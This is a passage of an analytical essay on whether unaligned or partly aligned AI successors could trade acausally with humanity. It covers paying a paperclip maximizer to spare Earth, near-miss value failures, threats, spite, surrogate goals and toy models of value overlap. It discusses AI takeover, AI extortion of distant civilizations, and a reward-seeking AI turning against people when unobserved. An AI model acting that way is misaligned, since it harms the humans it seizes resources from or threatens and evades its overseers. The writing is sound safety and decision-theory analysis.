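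The proposer did not recommend the scheme as an engineering approach and preferred an aligned AI, which would give people more time to decide what they want. The proposer guessed roughly that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms might recover 25% of the value humans lose by failing at alignment, but thought more reflection could move that figure to zero or above 90%.

### Why an alien optimizer would need payment

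Matolcsi wrote his essay largely in reply to Soares, who had argued that sound decision theory does not make an AI generous. A paperclip maximizer cooperates with its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma because doing so gets it more paperclips. If its opponent is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the AI defects, because the rock will do the same thing regardless. Soares thinks humans who release an AI without knowing whether it will reciprocate are like the rock.

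To get anything back, the creators would have to make their decision depend on what the AI will do. Suppose they release any AI that seems to have a 50% chance of giving them half the universe. An AI that plans to keep everything can look the same to them, so it is just as likely to be released, and it makes twice as many paperclips. To tell the two apart, the creators would need to understand the AI's mind in great detail, and with that much understanding they could probably build an aligned AI. Another AI project may also be close behind. The paperclip maximizer could then offer the next AI a share of the universe in a deal that excludes the humans, who have no say in what that AI does.

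This is a strong argument against expecting an AI to reward its creators for releasing it. It is a weaker argument against expecting the AI to trade with distant partners that can predict it well and have something to offer. Some critics agreed that humans would not get half the universe but thought Soares had not ruled out a much smaller share, such as a planet.

### Who could pay, and how thinly the payment spreads

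In Matolcsi's deal between branches of history, humans who had succeeded at alignment would pay by running realistic simulations of civilizations about to build AI. An AI that took over in a simulation and left the humans there alone would receive ten real planets, and one that harmed them would get at most a server to run on. A paperclip maximizer that can't tell whether it is in such a simulation therefore risks losing one planet for a chance of gaining ten. If p is the probability that it is in one, sparing Earth pays when

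10p > 1 − p

so p has to be above 1/11, or about 9%.

Matolcsi regards this as another form of acausal trade, and several commenters thought the simulations were a distraction. To describe the trade without simulations, let h be the fraction of branches that humans control and k the number of planets they give for each Earth. The AI gains when h × k > 1 − h. If humans win in only one branch in a thousand, they have to offer about a thousand planets, which is still a negligible part of what they would own.

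An AI doesn't need human values to make these trades. Matolcsi even worries that training on human data could give an AI strong preferences about people that would make it wrong to give that AI ten planets. This objection wouldn't apply to an AI that would only use the planets to make paperclips.

The AI could lose more than one planet's worth of resources by sparing people if doing so delayed its expansion into space. Matolcsi estimates that it would lose at most one part in a hundred million of the resources within reach from a year's delay. He thinks humans who had succeeded at alignment could easily set aside about one part in ten million of theirs. On these figures, the trade would make up for the AI's loss if humans succeeded at alignment in about one branch in eleven. If the delay were only a month, about one branch in 120 would be enough.

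In the comments on Matolcsi's essay, Soares doubts that human-controlled branches are that common. Someone who gives humanity a 50% chance may be unsure whether almost all branches succeed or almost all fail. If turning failure into success would take 75 lucky quantum coin flips, the surviving branches would make up only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total, about one in 4 × 10²². Humans in those branches could not buy a single star for the other branches, even with everything they owned.

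One critic tried to show that the fraction must be larger. Suppose Soares's work lowers the risk of AI takeover by one part in ten billion. A tiny quantum difference decades ago could have decided whether he was born, so chance alone must be able to change the outcome in at least about that proportion of branches. Humans who won in one branch in ten billion could still trade for a planet, but not for a year's delay, which at Matolcsi's price would take about a hundred times everything they owned.

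Soares agreed that going back 50 years would very likely allow chance to change the outcome, because different people would be born. But he argued that humans in branches that split off so long ago would have less reason to care about the people alive here, and far more doomed populations to save. They also could not tell which civilizations had existed and failed, so they would have to divide what they offered among all the plausible ones, including vast numbers that never existed. Each AI might then get next to nothing. Nor would they know what each AI wanted, which might be paperclips or giant gold obelisks.

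The reply is that survivors can pick at random which AI goal to benefit. Suppose a victorious AI is equally likely to have any of 2¹⁰⁰ goals. In each human-controlled branch, the survivors pick one goal and give an AI with that goal all the resources they set aside for trade. AIs with any given goal then control 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the branches humans lost and receive resources in 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the branches humans control, so the variety of goals does not change the ratio of what these AIs receive to what they give up. This works only if the survivors pick each goal about as often as victorious AIs have it.

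While negotiating the terms of a bet with Soares, Matolcsi persuaded him to drop the objection about civilizations that never existed. Soares accepted that AIs would on the whole control more if they took such deals, as long as the simulated AIs had the same range of goals as real ones and no AI could tell whether it was simulated. His doubts about how many branches survive, and how much they would be willing to offer, do not depend on that objection.

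Matolcsi also expects competition from other AIs. One that wanted staples might offer the paperclip maximizer planets full of paperclips in exchange for Earth. He thinks such an AI would struggle to outbid humans. If both AIs value every planet equally, then after adjusting for how many branches each controls, any offer large enough to benefit the seller would not benefit the buyer. Humans can offer more because some of them would gladly give up many planets for the one where their families live.

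Future humans may not want to honor the trade, though. A total utilitarian would see giving up ten planets to save one as a loss. Matolcsi wants people to commit to the plan while they still fear for their own lives, but some commenters doubted that a promise made now could bind descendants who would already be safe.

Alien species could also contribute. One commenter guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources, and that one part in a hundred million of the expected total would be enough to keep an AI from killing people. Soares compares this to an insurance pool whose members tend to fail together, which would make the premiums high. He thinks a paperclip maximizer is more likely to keep scans of human brains and sell them to aliens it meets. He sees Matolcsi's plan as a version of that sale. He grants that some buyers might be honoring an agreement to rescue one another,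 but he expects others to do whatever they like with the people they bought. The paperclip maximizer would sell to either kind of buyer, so what happened to those people would depend on the buyer's values.

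## The case that almost-right values make a partner a rival or a danger

An AI with alien values would have little use for scans of human brains except to trade them. An AI with almost-human values might want human-like minds for its own purposes, and people who hold this position worry about how it would treat those minds. They can accept that some overlap in values makes cooperation easier, but they deny that more overlap always makes an AI safer, because some AIs with almost-human values may be worse for humans than AIs with alien values.

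How such an AI could cause harm depends on where it is. An AI in a galaxy forever out of reach can't take resources from humans, however similar its values are to theirs. It could still harm humans who care about what happens throughout the universe. It might fill its own region with things they hate, win help from other civilizations that would otherwise have gone to humans, or threaten to create what they most want to prevent. An AI that can reach the same resources as humans could do all of this and also compete with them for energy and matter.

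### Producing what humans hate

Brian Tomasik makes the argument about near misses in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. A paperclip maximizer doesn't value creating minds, but an AI that cares about almost the same things as humans might create vast numbers of creatures that humans would sympathize with. If the AI got something wrong, those creatures could suffer.

Tomasik's extreme case is SignFlip. Developers give an AI a perfect representation of humanity's utility function, V, and tell it to maximize V. A cosmic ray then flips a sign in the AI's memory, so it maximizes −V instead. The AI uses its perfect representation of human values to find the outcome the developers would hate most, and it fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. He calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would protect against cosmic rays, and independent teams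 could check each other's work for a misplaced minus sign.

People do make mistakes of this kind, though. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. A campaign aide meant to call the email illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and the hackers got into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

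In MisconfiguredMinds, which Tomasik considers slightly more realistic, humans ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds abnormal brains that suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. This universe would contain far less suffering than the one in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any.

Compassion that extends to animals could make the result worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate 28 cows with the resources needed for one human. Many animal advocates value a cow at more than 1/28 of a human, so by their values, a universe of misconfigured cows would contain more suffering than a universe of misconfigured humans.

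A near miss can happen without a technical fault. Tomasik imagines Anthony, who spreads compassion for animals because he wants people to protect them and their environment. He persuades Briana, who notices how much animals suffer in the wild and campaigns to reduce their habitats. Anthony would have been better off if she had taken up an unrelated interest, such as stamp collecting. A partial-value successor could work against its creators' goals in the same way if it inherited their compassion but not their love of nature.

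These cases matter more to people who want to prevent something rare than to people who want to create it. The universe will contain few paperclips by default, so an AI that wanted to minimize paperclips could hardly make things worse for someone who likes them. Suffering is different. Suppose the universe will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Concern about suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, whereas SignFlip would produce the maximum. If that concern creates a chance p of SignFlip, it does more harm than good on average when

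p × 1 > 10⁻⁶

Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic. He suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good among people who can study such questions, but he is less sure about writing it into an AI. His doubt makes it less clear that a successor that kept only a dislike of suffering would be a useful ally.

Changing which values developers aim for does not remove the danger. SignFlip would be less terrible if the AI's original goal counted only happiness, since reversing that goal would give the AI no reason to create suffering. But an AI with that goal would try to create enormous numbers of happy minds, which is how MisconfiguredMinds begins. An AI that cared only about preventing suffering would avoid MisconfiguredMinds but would be disastrous if its goal were reversed.

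Tomasik compares the overall risk of a near miss to the hump-shaped Laffer curve from economics. Without alignment research, AIs would end up with goals like making paperclips, and the risk would be close to zero. It would also be zero if alignment research succeeded perfectly. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so more research could raise or lower it, depending on which side of the peak humanity is on. He thinks people worried about near misses can do more by studying how to avoid them than by pushing for more or less alignment research in general. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* similarly suggests that even if humans lose control of an AI, they might be able to keep it from having actively terrible values.

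The curve leaves out every other source of suffering, and Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse overall. An AI that built misconfigured minds might still understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agony, whereas a paperclip maximizer would be willing to simulate people or animals in unbearable pain if that helped it solve a problem. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness, create far fewer conscious beings than an aligned AI would, and so perhaps cause less suffering. But outcomes like SignFlip could be so bad that even a very small chance of them would outweigh everything else. Tomasik has no firm opinion on which of these considerations weighs more.

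SignFlip is better evidence of how developers make mistakes than of whether similar values are dangerous. The AI's design differs from the intended one by a single sign, but its values are the exact opposite, so its value overlap with humans is −1. The risk is that someone who knows only that a distant AI's creators almost succeeded will mistake it for a partner with near-human values. Someone who knew the AI's values would not make that mistake.

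It would also be impossible to trade with. Any change that humans welcomed would be just as bad for the AI. If it had the same weight as a human civilization in the common goal that Oesterheld proposes, their contributions would cancel:

λV + λ(−V) = 0

The other participants would then have no reason to do anything for either of them. By contrast, an AI that built misconfigured minds would not want them to suffer, and might switch to a better design in return for a fairly small favor.

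### Competing for help from others

In 2024 the alignment researcher Neyman asked in *Eric Neyman's Shortform* whether a future under misaligned AI would be worth roughly nothing by people's own values or still have substantial value. One commenter guessed that acausal trade accounts for half the value of such a future. Another thought the value was more likely to be negative, partly out of concern about suffering and partly because unaligned AIs would compete with aligned AIs and their civilizations in the "acausal economy".

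The worried commenter had in mind distant AIs that others could manipulate or take over acausally. One of them might, for example, work out what a more powerful agent would demand and give in to that demand. An unaligned AI from Earth could race against aligned AIs elsewhere to control these distant AIs. The commenter thought this might matter more than anything the AI did at home. The region Earth can reach may be so small compared with everything else that most of the good or harm our civilization does comes from acausal influence. An unaligned AI could then do some good locally but much more harm elsewhere.

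The more hopeful commenter called the competition a reasonable concern but doubted that extortion would make up much of the acausal economy. They thought agents were unlikely to extort more than 5% of usable resources, weighted by how much one cares about those resources, and guessed that the additional gains from trade might be worth 10% of the value of our universe. The commenter was "wildly uncertain" about both figures, and no model supports either. The percentages are comparable only if our universe is about as well suited to extortion as to trade.

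The commenter also rejected the argument from size. A civilization with a small share of all resources can do little good directly, but it also has little to offer distant agents, so its acausal influence should shrink in proportion. Acausal influence would matter more than local action only if distant agents cared unusually strongly about what happened here. This seems right for ordinary trade but is less clear for manipulation, where a small agent might gain a lot by exploiting a weakness in a much larger one.

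An AI with almost-human values may still be a less harmful competitor than a paperclip maximizer. Suppose a third civilization is willing to use ten galaxies for somebody else's values. If a paperclip maximizer gets the galaxies instead of humans, humans lose ten galaxies' worth of value. If the galaxies go to a successor whose values half overlap with human values, humans lose five. The similar successor therefore does more harm on average only if it is more than twice as likely as the paperclip maximizer to take the galaxies from humans.

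An AI successor with almost-right values could compete with humans for help from other civilizations. A civilization that wanted to support anyone who cared about happiness might divide its help between humans and the successor, and give a paperclip maximizer nothing. But in the common pool that Oesterheld describes, a new participant also contributes resources, so the others don't necessarily get less. The argument that the successor is a competitor is strongest where agents take resources by manipulation or extortion and give nothing back.

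### Threats

Forethought illustrates a value-destroying threat with an example. Bob cares a lot about cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she would use for things he considers worthless. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

A distant Alice could not send Bob her demand, so she would have to expect him to work out that she had made it and to comply by doing something she wanted in his own region. If she can predict that Bob would never give in, a threat gains her nothing, and carrying it out wastes resources. This is why the hopeful commenter under Neyman's post expected threats to destroy less value than acausal trade creates.

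Agents may enter a dangerous commitment race, in which each hurries to bind itself to a demand before the others can bind themselves to refuse. One commenter thought a simple policy would probably prevent this. Under the policy, an agent commits that once it understands what the right approach to commitments would have been, it will act as though it had followed that approach all along. Another commenter was more worried, because the policy helps only if other agents can predict that someone will follow it, and an agent that has already committed itself to a threat might carry it out anyway.

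An AI with almost-human values might be better at making threats because it knows what humans care about, which also helps it trade with them. A paperclip maximizer might not know that humans mind suffering, let alone which kinds they mind most. But both advantages would disappear if superintelligent AIs could work out what distant minds value.

Sharing human values also makes some threats harder to carry out. Alice can easily threaten animals because their pain means nothing to her. If she cared about it half as much as Bob does, carrying out the threat would hurt her too, and Bob would have more reason to think she was bluffing. A successor that shares only some human values can therefore threaten the ones it lacks without risking anything it cares about, while an alien optimizer can do this with all human values. The most dangerous AI may be one that understands suffering as well as humans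 do but doesn't mind it.

Even rare threats could cancel the gains from trade. The hopeful commenter guessed that the worst use of a given amount of computation might be five times as bad as the best use is good. If so, carrying out threats with just 2% of resources would do enough harm to cancel a gain of 10%:

2% × 5 = 10%

The commenter's 5% limit on extortion doesn't rule this out, because it covers the resources that agents obtain by extortion, while most of the damage would come from agents carrying out threats that failed.

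Forethought considers a future in which carried-out threats use up a small but meaningful share of resources. The value of that future depends on how good and bad things add up. If there is a limit to how good a future can be, but extra good things can make up for bad ones, a mostly great future is still likely unless bad things weigh much more heavily than good ones. On some views, though, good and bad things count separately, each toward its own limit. Once the good things reach their limit, adding more can't make up for the harm. Forethought expects a large civilization to reach both limits, so if the limits are equal, the future would be worth nothing at best. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, the future would probably be worse than nothing.

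The risk of threats weakens the case for trading with alien optimizers, even for people with resource-satiable values. If those people also think that good and bad things count separately, a few executed threats could outweigh everything they gained from trade.

Extortion can do harm even if nobody carries out a threat. Forethought notes that people with the right moral views may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to those who are more willing. It is also unsure whether different groups would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last. Distant civilizations could not share one. Forethought says it has not studied threats in depth, and there is little public writing on them, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

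Generosity can create a similar problem without any explicit threat. Some Buddhists buy captive animals and set them free, a practice called mercy release. Tomasik cites a case in which organizations ordered birds in bulk from retailers, and hunters waited to recapture the birds once they were released. A civilization that reliably rewarded others for no longer hurting conscious minds could likewise give them a reason to start. To avoid this, it could reward only those who would have caused the suffering even without the prospect of a reward, but it would have to know why a distant AI acted as it did.

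### Spite and surrogate goals

A threatener usually prefers its target to give in, but a spiteful one may also enjoy carrying out the threat. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as wanting, for its own sake and at least under some conditions, to frustrate what other agents want. This includes a general wish to harm others, hatred of a particular group, and a desire for revenge that goes beyond deterring future wrongs.

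Spite makes peaceful agreements harder to reach. Suppose two AIs can reach the same 100 galaxies. A war would destroy 40 of them, and the stronger AI has a three-in-four chance of winning the remaining 60. It can expect 45 galaxies from fighting and the weaker AI can expect 15, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives the stronger AI between 45 and 85. Now suppose the stronger AI is spiteful and counts each galaxy the other gets as half a galaxy lost. It will accept x galaxies only if

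x − ½(100 − x) ≥ 45 − ½ × 15

which means that x must be at least about 58. Peace is still possible, but fewer agreements would satisfy both sides, and if neither knows what the other will accept, they are more likely to end up fighting.

AIs could learn spite from humans along with other values. A general wish to harm others is rare in humans, but a desire to punish wrongdoers is nearly universal. Macé and colleagues cite a review suggesting that people who take revenge don't consciously think about deterrence, and sometimes act in ways that make no sense as deterrence. An AI that imitated them, or tried to infer their preferences, could become vengeful too. Both this paper and Tomasik's essay mention religious traditions that condemn sinners to eternal torment. A successor with a human sense of justice but no human mercy could be much worse than one with neither.

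But an AI could become spiteful even if its values were otherwise unlike human values. Training could make it spiteful by rewarding it for doing better than its competitors, since harming them would then improve its score. It might also become spiteful because other agents give in more readily to an opponent that doesn't mind a damaging fight.

Developers could reduce these pressures by scoring AIs on their absolute performance, using fewer zero-sum games in training, and removing spiteful examples from human feedback. Macé and colleagues are not confident that this would work in an AI that turned out misaligned. Developers would have to predict how motives that form during training affect the AI's final goals, and nobody can yet do that reliably.

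Removing spite could also backfire if the AI shares some human values, because other agents might see the AI as an easier target and offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since other agents may not know how spiteful the AI is or may already have fixed their demands. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

Another remedy, a surrogate goal, would redirect threats toward something harmless. A civilization that wants to prevent suffering could also come to care about preventing anyone from arranging rocks in a certain pattern. It would have to care sincerely, and just enough that someone could demand as much by threatening to arrange the rocks as by threatening to cause suffering. If the civilization refused the demand and the threatener carried out the threat, the result would be a pattern of rocks instead of suffering. The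 new goal should hardly affect the civilization's behavior otherwise, because nobody has any other reason to make the pattern.

Surrogate goals belong to a class of bargaining strategies called safe Pareto improvements, which aim to make some outcomes less harmful without leaving any party worse off. Surrogate goals do not stop extortion, since the civilization may still give in. They also work only if the threatener believes that the goal is sincere and will last, even after the civilization modifies itself or builds new AIs. A distant threatener would have to infer this without contact.

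An AI that shared some of the human dislike of suffering would have its own reason to threaten the rocks instead, but one that enjoyed causing suffering would not. Surrogate goals therefore work best against threateners that don't care what they threaten, including most alien optimizers.

### Rivalry within reach

If an AI successor can reach the same galaxies as humans, similar values may lead to conflict or remove any reason for it. Suppose both can reach 100 galaxies, and humans value a galaxy at 1 unit if it is used exactly as they would like.

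| What the two sides want | Value to humans if they control all 100 galaxies | Value to humans if the AI controls all 100 | What humans gain by winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each wants to own galaxies itself | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Each wants to own more galaxies than the other | 100 | −100 | 200 |
| Both want happiness, whoever creates it | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Humans value the AI's kind of happiness half as much as their own | 100 | 50 | 50 |
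| Humans want happiness and the AI wants paperclips | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Two agents with identical values can still be rivals if each agent's goal refers to itself. If a person's wish to be rich were copied into an AI, the AI would want to be rich itself and would compete with the person. Two agents who each want to own the same things have as much to fight over as one that wants happiness and one that wants paperclips. They would have nothing to fight over if both simply wanted there to be happiness.

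Many human wants are of this kind. Forethought notes that people want to avoid starving themselves much more than they want others to avoid it. It also suggests that some very rich future people might collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to themselves, or want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals. Inheriting these wants could make a successor a worse neighbor.

Most of this rivalry disappears between agents who can never meet, because each can own everything in its own region without taking anything from the other. Competition for rank is an exception. An AI that wanted more shrines than anyone else in the universe would be worse off whenever a distant rival built one, and would have reason to discourage the rival from building them.

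Agents that can reach the same resources can become rivals even if their final goals are completely different, because most large projects need energy. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with a shell to capture its light. Leaving a hole so that sunlight could reach Earth would reduce the energy it captures by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77, and he would not give $77 to everyone who asked. Offering to trade might not help either, since Arnault would buy a cookie for $77 only if he wanted it that much and couldn't get one for less.

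Thompson (2025) is more hopeful. In his economic model, an AI that wants to acquire resources may hold back from taking everything even if it doesn't care about people. If people can flee to a rival AI, competition limits how badly each AI can treat them. An AI with no rivals has a stake in everything people will produce, so it does better by taking a share of it than by ruining them. And if an AI has no long-term stake in humanity, people can withhold future work unless it trades with them.

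All three mechanisms require people to produce something the AI wants. The essay about the Sun suggests a superintelligence might be able to use people's sunlight to make anything they offered more efficiently than they could. If so, Thompson's AI would have no reason to hold back. His argument is more convincing for the period before AIs can replace most human work.

Humans might also avoid conflict by giving an AI what it wants, if that takes few resources. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares an AI that wants reward to a hungry dog. Hunger makes the dog more obedient as long as obeying is the best way to get food. But when the dog is out of its trainer's sight or finds a spilled bag of food, it is less helpful than a well-fed dog. An AI doing research that people can't check is in a similar position, so it could turn from cooperating with people to working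 against them if they don't meet its easily satisfied wants.

Trade is easiest if the AI wants something that humans can spare. A paperclip maximizer has no attachment to Earth and would exchange it for ten other planets. An AI that had inherited a human love of Earth, and wanted the planet for itself, might refuse any number of substitutes.

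## How overlap changes total value and the gain from trade

An AI that loved Earth might refuse to trade it away, but humans might also like more of what it did with its other galaxies. Two toy models help separate a partner's total value from the value that trading with it adds. Both assume that a human civilization and a distant AI have equal resources and cooperate fully, so each can count on the other to make the matching choice.

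### Values as directions

In the first model, each civilization picks a direction in a space of possible outcomes. The value it produces, by its own standards, is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the one it likes best. This value is 1 if the directions match, about 0.71 at 45 degrees, zero at a right angle and negative beyond that. Value overlap, v, is the cosine of the angle between the two civilizations' favorite directions. It is 1 if they want the same thing, 0 if each is indifferent to what the other wants, and −1 if each wants exactly what the other hates.

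Without trade, humans get 1 unit from their own civilization and v units from the AI's, or 1 + v in total. If both civilizations choose the direction halfway between their favorites, each produces the cosine of half the angle for both sides. Humans then get twice that cosine, which equals

√(2(1 + v))

| Overlap (v) | Value to humans without trade | Value to humans with trade | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
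| −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

Partners with closer values are worth more in total, but trading with them adds less.

Trade is possible because a civilization loses very little when it starts to move toward its partner's values. When v is 0, a civilization that turns 10 degrees toward its partner loses 1.5% of a unit and gives the partner 17% of one. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, makes the same point about any smooth range of options. An agent already doing the best it can for itself loses almost nothing by changing course slightly to help another.

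The gain is largest when v is −0.5, so by this measure, the best trading partner somewhat dislikes what humans want. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes a pair like this. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists want to eliminate most of that suffering even if the ecosystems are lost. Each side has a 50% chance of taking control and values complete victory at 100, so each expects 50 from fighting. But if the welfarists remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, each side might get about 60. Tomasik expects such gains whenever two sets of values are not polar opposites. The gain in the model also disappears when v reaches −1.

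Overlap and trade partly substitute for each other. Raising the overlap v from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.50 units to total value if the two sides never trade, but only 0.32 if they do. So developers who expected a misaligned AI to trade well would have less reason to give it human values, though they would still have some, because total value rises with overlap whether or not the two sides trade.

### A good that both sides neglect

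In the second model, each civilization can build a private good, worth 1 unit to itself and nothing to the other, or a shared good, worth k units to both. Each gets 1 unit if both build private goods and 2k if both build shared ones. Cooperation therefore pays when k is above ½. If k is above 1, though, each side will build the shared good anyway, because it prefers that good to its private one. Trade adds something only when k is between ½ and 1, and the gain is then

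2k − 1

The gain from trade is 0.2 when k is 0.6 and 0.8 when k is 0.9. If k rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the gain falls from 0.98 to zero, but the total value humans get only rises from 1.98 to 2.02. At 0.99, humans need trade to get nearly half of that value, while at 1.01 they get all of it even if acausal trade turns out to be a mistake.

Overlap reduces the gain from trade in the first model because the AI already acts on the shared values when it acts alone. In the second model, overlap creates the gain because the AI would neglect those values without trade. Suppose one successor fills its galaxies with happy minds because it likes them best. Another prefers monuments, but would consider a galaxy of happy minds 90% as good. Without trade, humans who want happy minds get a lot from the first successor and nothing from the second. Trade can change little about what the first does, but it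 might lead the second to switch to happy minds.

How much an AI neglects some of its values depends partly on how quickly its returns diminish. In the first model returns diminish, so an AI with several values puts some resources into each. In the second model returns are constant, so the AI puts everything into the project it values most. Critics of the hopeful estimate for partly utilitarian AIs had this second kind in mind when they warned that an AI might devote nothing to well-being. Such an AI would be disappointing without trade, but its neglected values could make it a good trading partner.

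Both sides can gain from trade even if they value the shared good unequally. Suppose it is worth 0.9 to humans and 0.3 to the AI. If both built only the shared good, the AI would get 0.6 and would rather have its private good. But humans could spend three quarters of their resources on the AI's private good and the rest on the shared one, while the AI built only the shared one. Humans would then get 0.9 × 1.25, and the AI would get 0.75 + 0.3 × 1.25. Both come to 1.125, which is more than the 1 each would get by building its own private good. When each side can build the other's private good as easily as its own, both can gain from trade as long as the shared good's values to the two sides add up to more than 1. An AI that placed no value on the shared good could not make this deal, so even a weak inherited concern for it can make trade possible.

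Two sides can also want the same object for unrelated reasons, as with the blissful and wise beings in Forethought's example. This helps the case for alien optimizers, but only if one object can serve both goals well. A computer made of paperclips could run happy minds, but probably far fewer than a better computer of the same mass. For humans who want as many happy minds as possible, its k might be close to zero. Having some values in common makes a good compromise product more likely, because both sides then start with an idea of what it should contain.

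### When many civilizations trade

With N civilizations, the threshold for k falls from ½ to 1/N. Economists study the same structure in public goods games. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* describes one in which each group member gets 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed pays 0.3 points to everybody in the group. A token is worth one point to a member who keeps it, so members do best individually by keeping them all. But if everyone contributes everything, each gets 60 points in a group of ten and 600 in a group of a hundred. Similarly, if a hundred civilizations each valued a shared good at only a fiftieth of their favorite project, and all of them built it, each would get 2 units instead of the 1 from its favorite project. They would all have to value the same good, wherever it was built.

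The first model gives a different result when extended to many civilizations. Suppose a hundred civilizations have equal resources and every pair has the same overlap, v. Without trade, each gets 1 + 99v. If all adopt an equally weighted compromise, each gets √(100(1 + 99v)).

| Overlap between each pair (v) | Value to each without trade | Value to each with trade | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
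| 0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 33.0 | 22.1 |
| 0.25 | 25.8 | 50.7 | 25.0 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 71.1 | 20.6 |
| 0.9 | 90.1 | 94.9 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |

The gain is now largest at an overlap of about one quarter, again because civilizations acting alone neglect what they share. Suppose the overlap comes from a single concern that all hundred civilizations share. When v is 0.1, a civilization acting alone spends 10% of its resources on that concern and the rest on things only it wants. In the compromise it spends 92% on the shared concern, because all hundred civilizations benefit. With no overlap, the compromise requires each civilization to divide its resources among a hundred unrelated goals.

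This version is probably more relevant, since acausal trade resembles a common pool more than a series of bargains. It favors partial-value successors over both alien optimizers and near-copies of humanity, at least if humans share the values those successors kept. If the other 99 civilizations had an overlap of 0.25 with one another but none with humans, an equally weighted compromise would focus on what the 99 had in common. Humans would get about 2 units, compared with 10 if nobody had anything in common. A fairer bargain might give humans more, but humans would still be asking the others to give up something nearly everybody in the pool wanted.

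### Whether diversity creates more to trade

An objection to both models is that they underestimate diversity. Ord argues in *Moral Trade* that a difference in moral views can be a reason to trade, just as differences in tastes or resources are, and the more varied a pool is, the more its members can probably do for one another. The models let partners want different things but assume that every civilization can produce the same things, so they leave out any gain from matching different wants to different opportunities.

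A thought experiment by Oesterheld helps show how large that gain could be. Two agents will each receive two buttons that control a distant cake machine, and each can press only one. The first button sends one cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 1.2 cakes to the other agent. The machine makes either strawberry or vanilla cakes, and we assume for simplicity that both are equally likely. One agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry.

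If a cake of the less-liked flavor is worth 1 unit and one of the better-liked flavor is worth 2, each agent can expect 1.5 units by pressing the selfish button. If each sends cake to the other, both can expect 1.8. They do better by agreeing in advance that whoever prefers the machine's flavor gets all the cake. That agent then receives 2.2 cakes worth 4.4 units, so each can expect 2.2 units. If their tastes were identical, they could expect no more than 1.8 each from any arrangement that treated them equally. Different tastes therefore increase each agent's expected gain from trade from 0.3 to 0.7 units.

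To get the extra gain, they have to commit before they know the flavor, because afterward one of them will be better off backing out. Distant civilizations would face the same problem once they learned what their regions were good for.

The example doesn't favor a completely alien partner, though, because both agents like both flavors and disagree only about which is better. If one had no use for cake, the other couldn't use this machine to benefit it. The best partner in a case like this wants many of the same things as humans but ranks them differently. An AI that inherited its creators' values in the wrong proportions could be such a partner. But if the two sides are like Forethought's rival worshippers, Annie and Bob, their similar interests add little to trade.

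### Comparing what different agents gain

In the tables, 1 unit for humans is what they can achieve with their own resources, so measuring how much they get, with or without trade, doesn't require comparing human satisfaction with an AI's. The two sides do need that comparison to choose the terms of a trade, because the midpoint is the obvious compromise only if a unit for one side counts as much as a unit for the other.

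MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that the agents' preferences don't fix the size of those units. Alice's choices show whether she prefers coffee to tea, and Bob's show whether he prefers beer to vodka, but their choices give no meaning to the claim that her preference is twice as strong as his. MacAskill and his coauthors favor rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance, which they argue gives each person an equal say.

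Treutlein argues that this method is wrong for acausal trade because it can leave a participant worse off. In his example, one agent can give up 1 unit to provide a second agent with 3, and the second can do nothing useful in return. Their utilities have equal variance across the possible outcomes, so under this method the first agent should make the transfer. A charitable agent might do so, but one that joined the compromise for its own benefit would not.

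Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which takes each side's gain over what it would get without a deal, multiplies the gains together, and picks the outcome with the largest product. Doubling all of an AI's utility numbers would double every product, so the choice would stay the same. The solution also never leaves any side worse off than it would be without a deal. In the first model it picks the midpoint, because the two sides are in identical positions. Treutlein thinks that distant agents might settle on it independently, since it is simple and follows from plausible principles. This is a guess about how aliens reason, based on what human economists found first.

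Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, suggests that bargaining makes people's utilities comparable, because they must decide both what they want and how badly they want it. Distant traders can't bargain directly, so each has to work out what the other would have insisted on. They also have to agree on what would have happened without a deal. Treutlein considers this no-deal outcome unsettled for agents who never negotiate. It matters a great deal if one side can improve its terms by threatening to do something worse than it otherwise would.

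He proves a version of what Oesterheld only suspected about biased compromises. When the available options vary smoothly and each region contributes separately to the total, agents who use different weights always miss some mutual gain. The loss can be small, however. In the first model with no overlap, two civilizations that each gave their own values 1.7 times the weight of the other's would still get 1.37 units, compared with 1.41 from the even compromise.

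### Unequal partners

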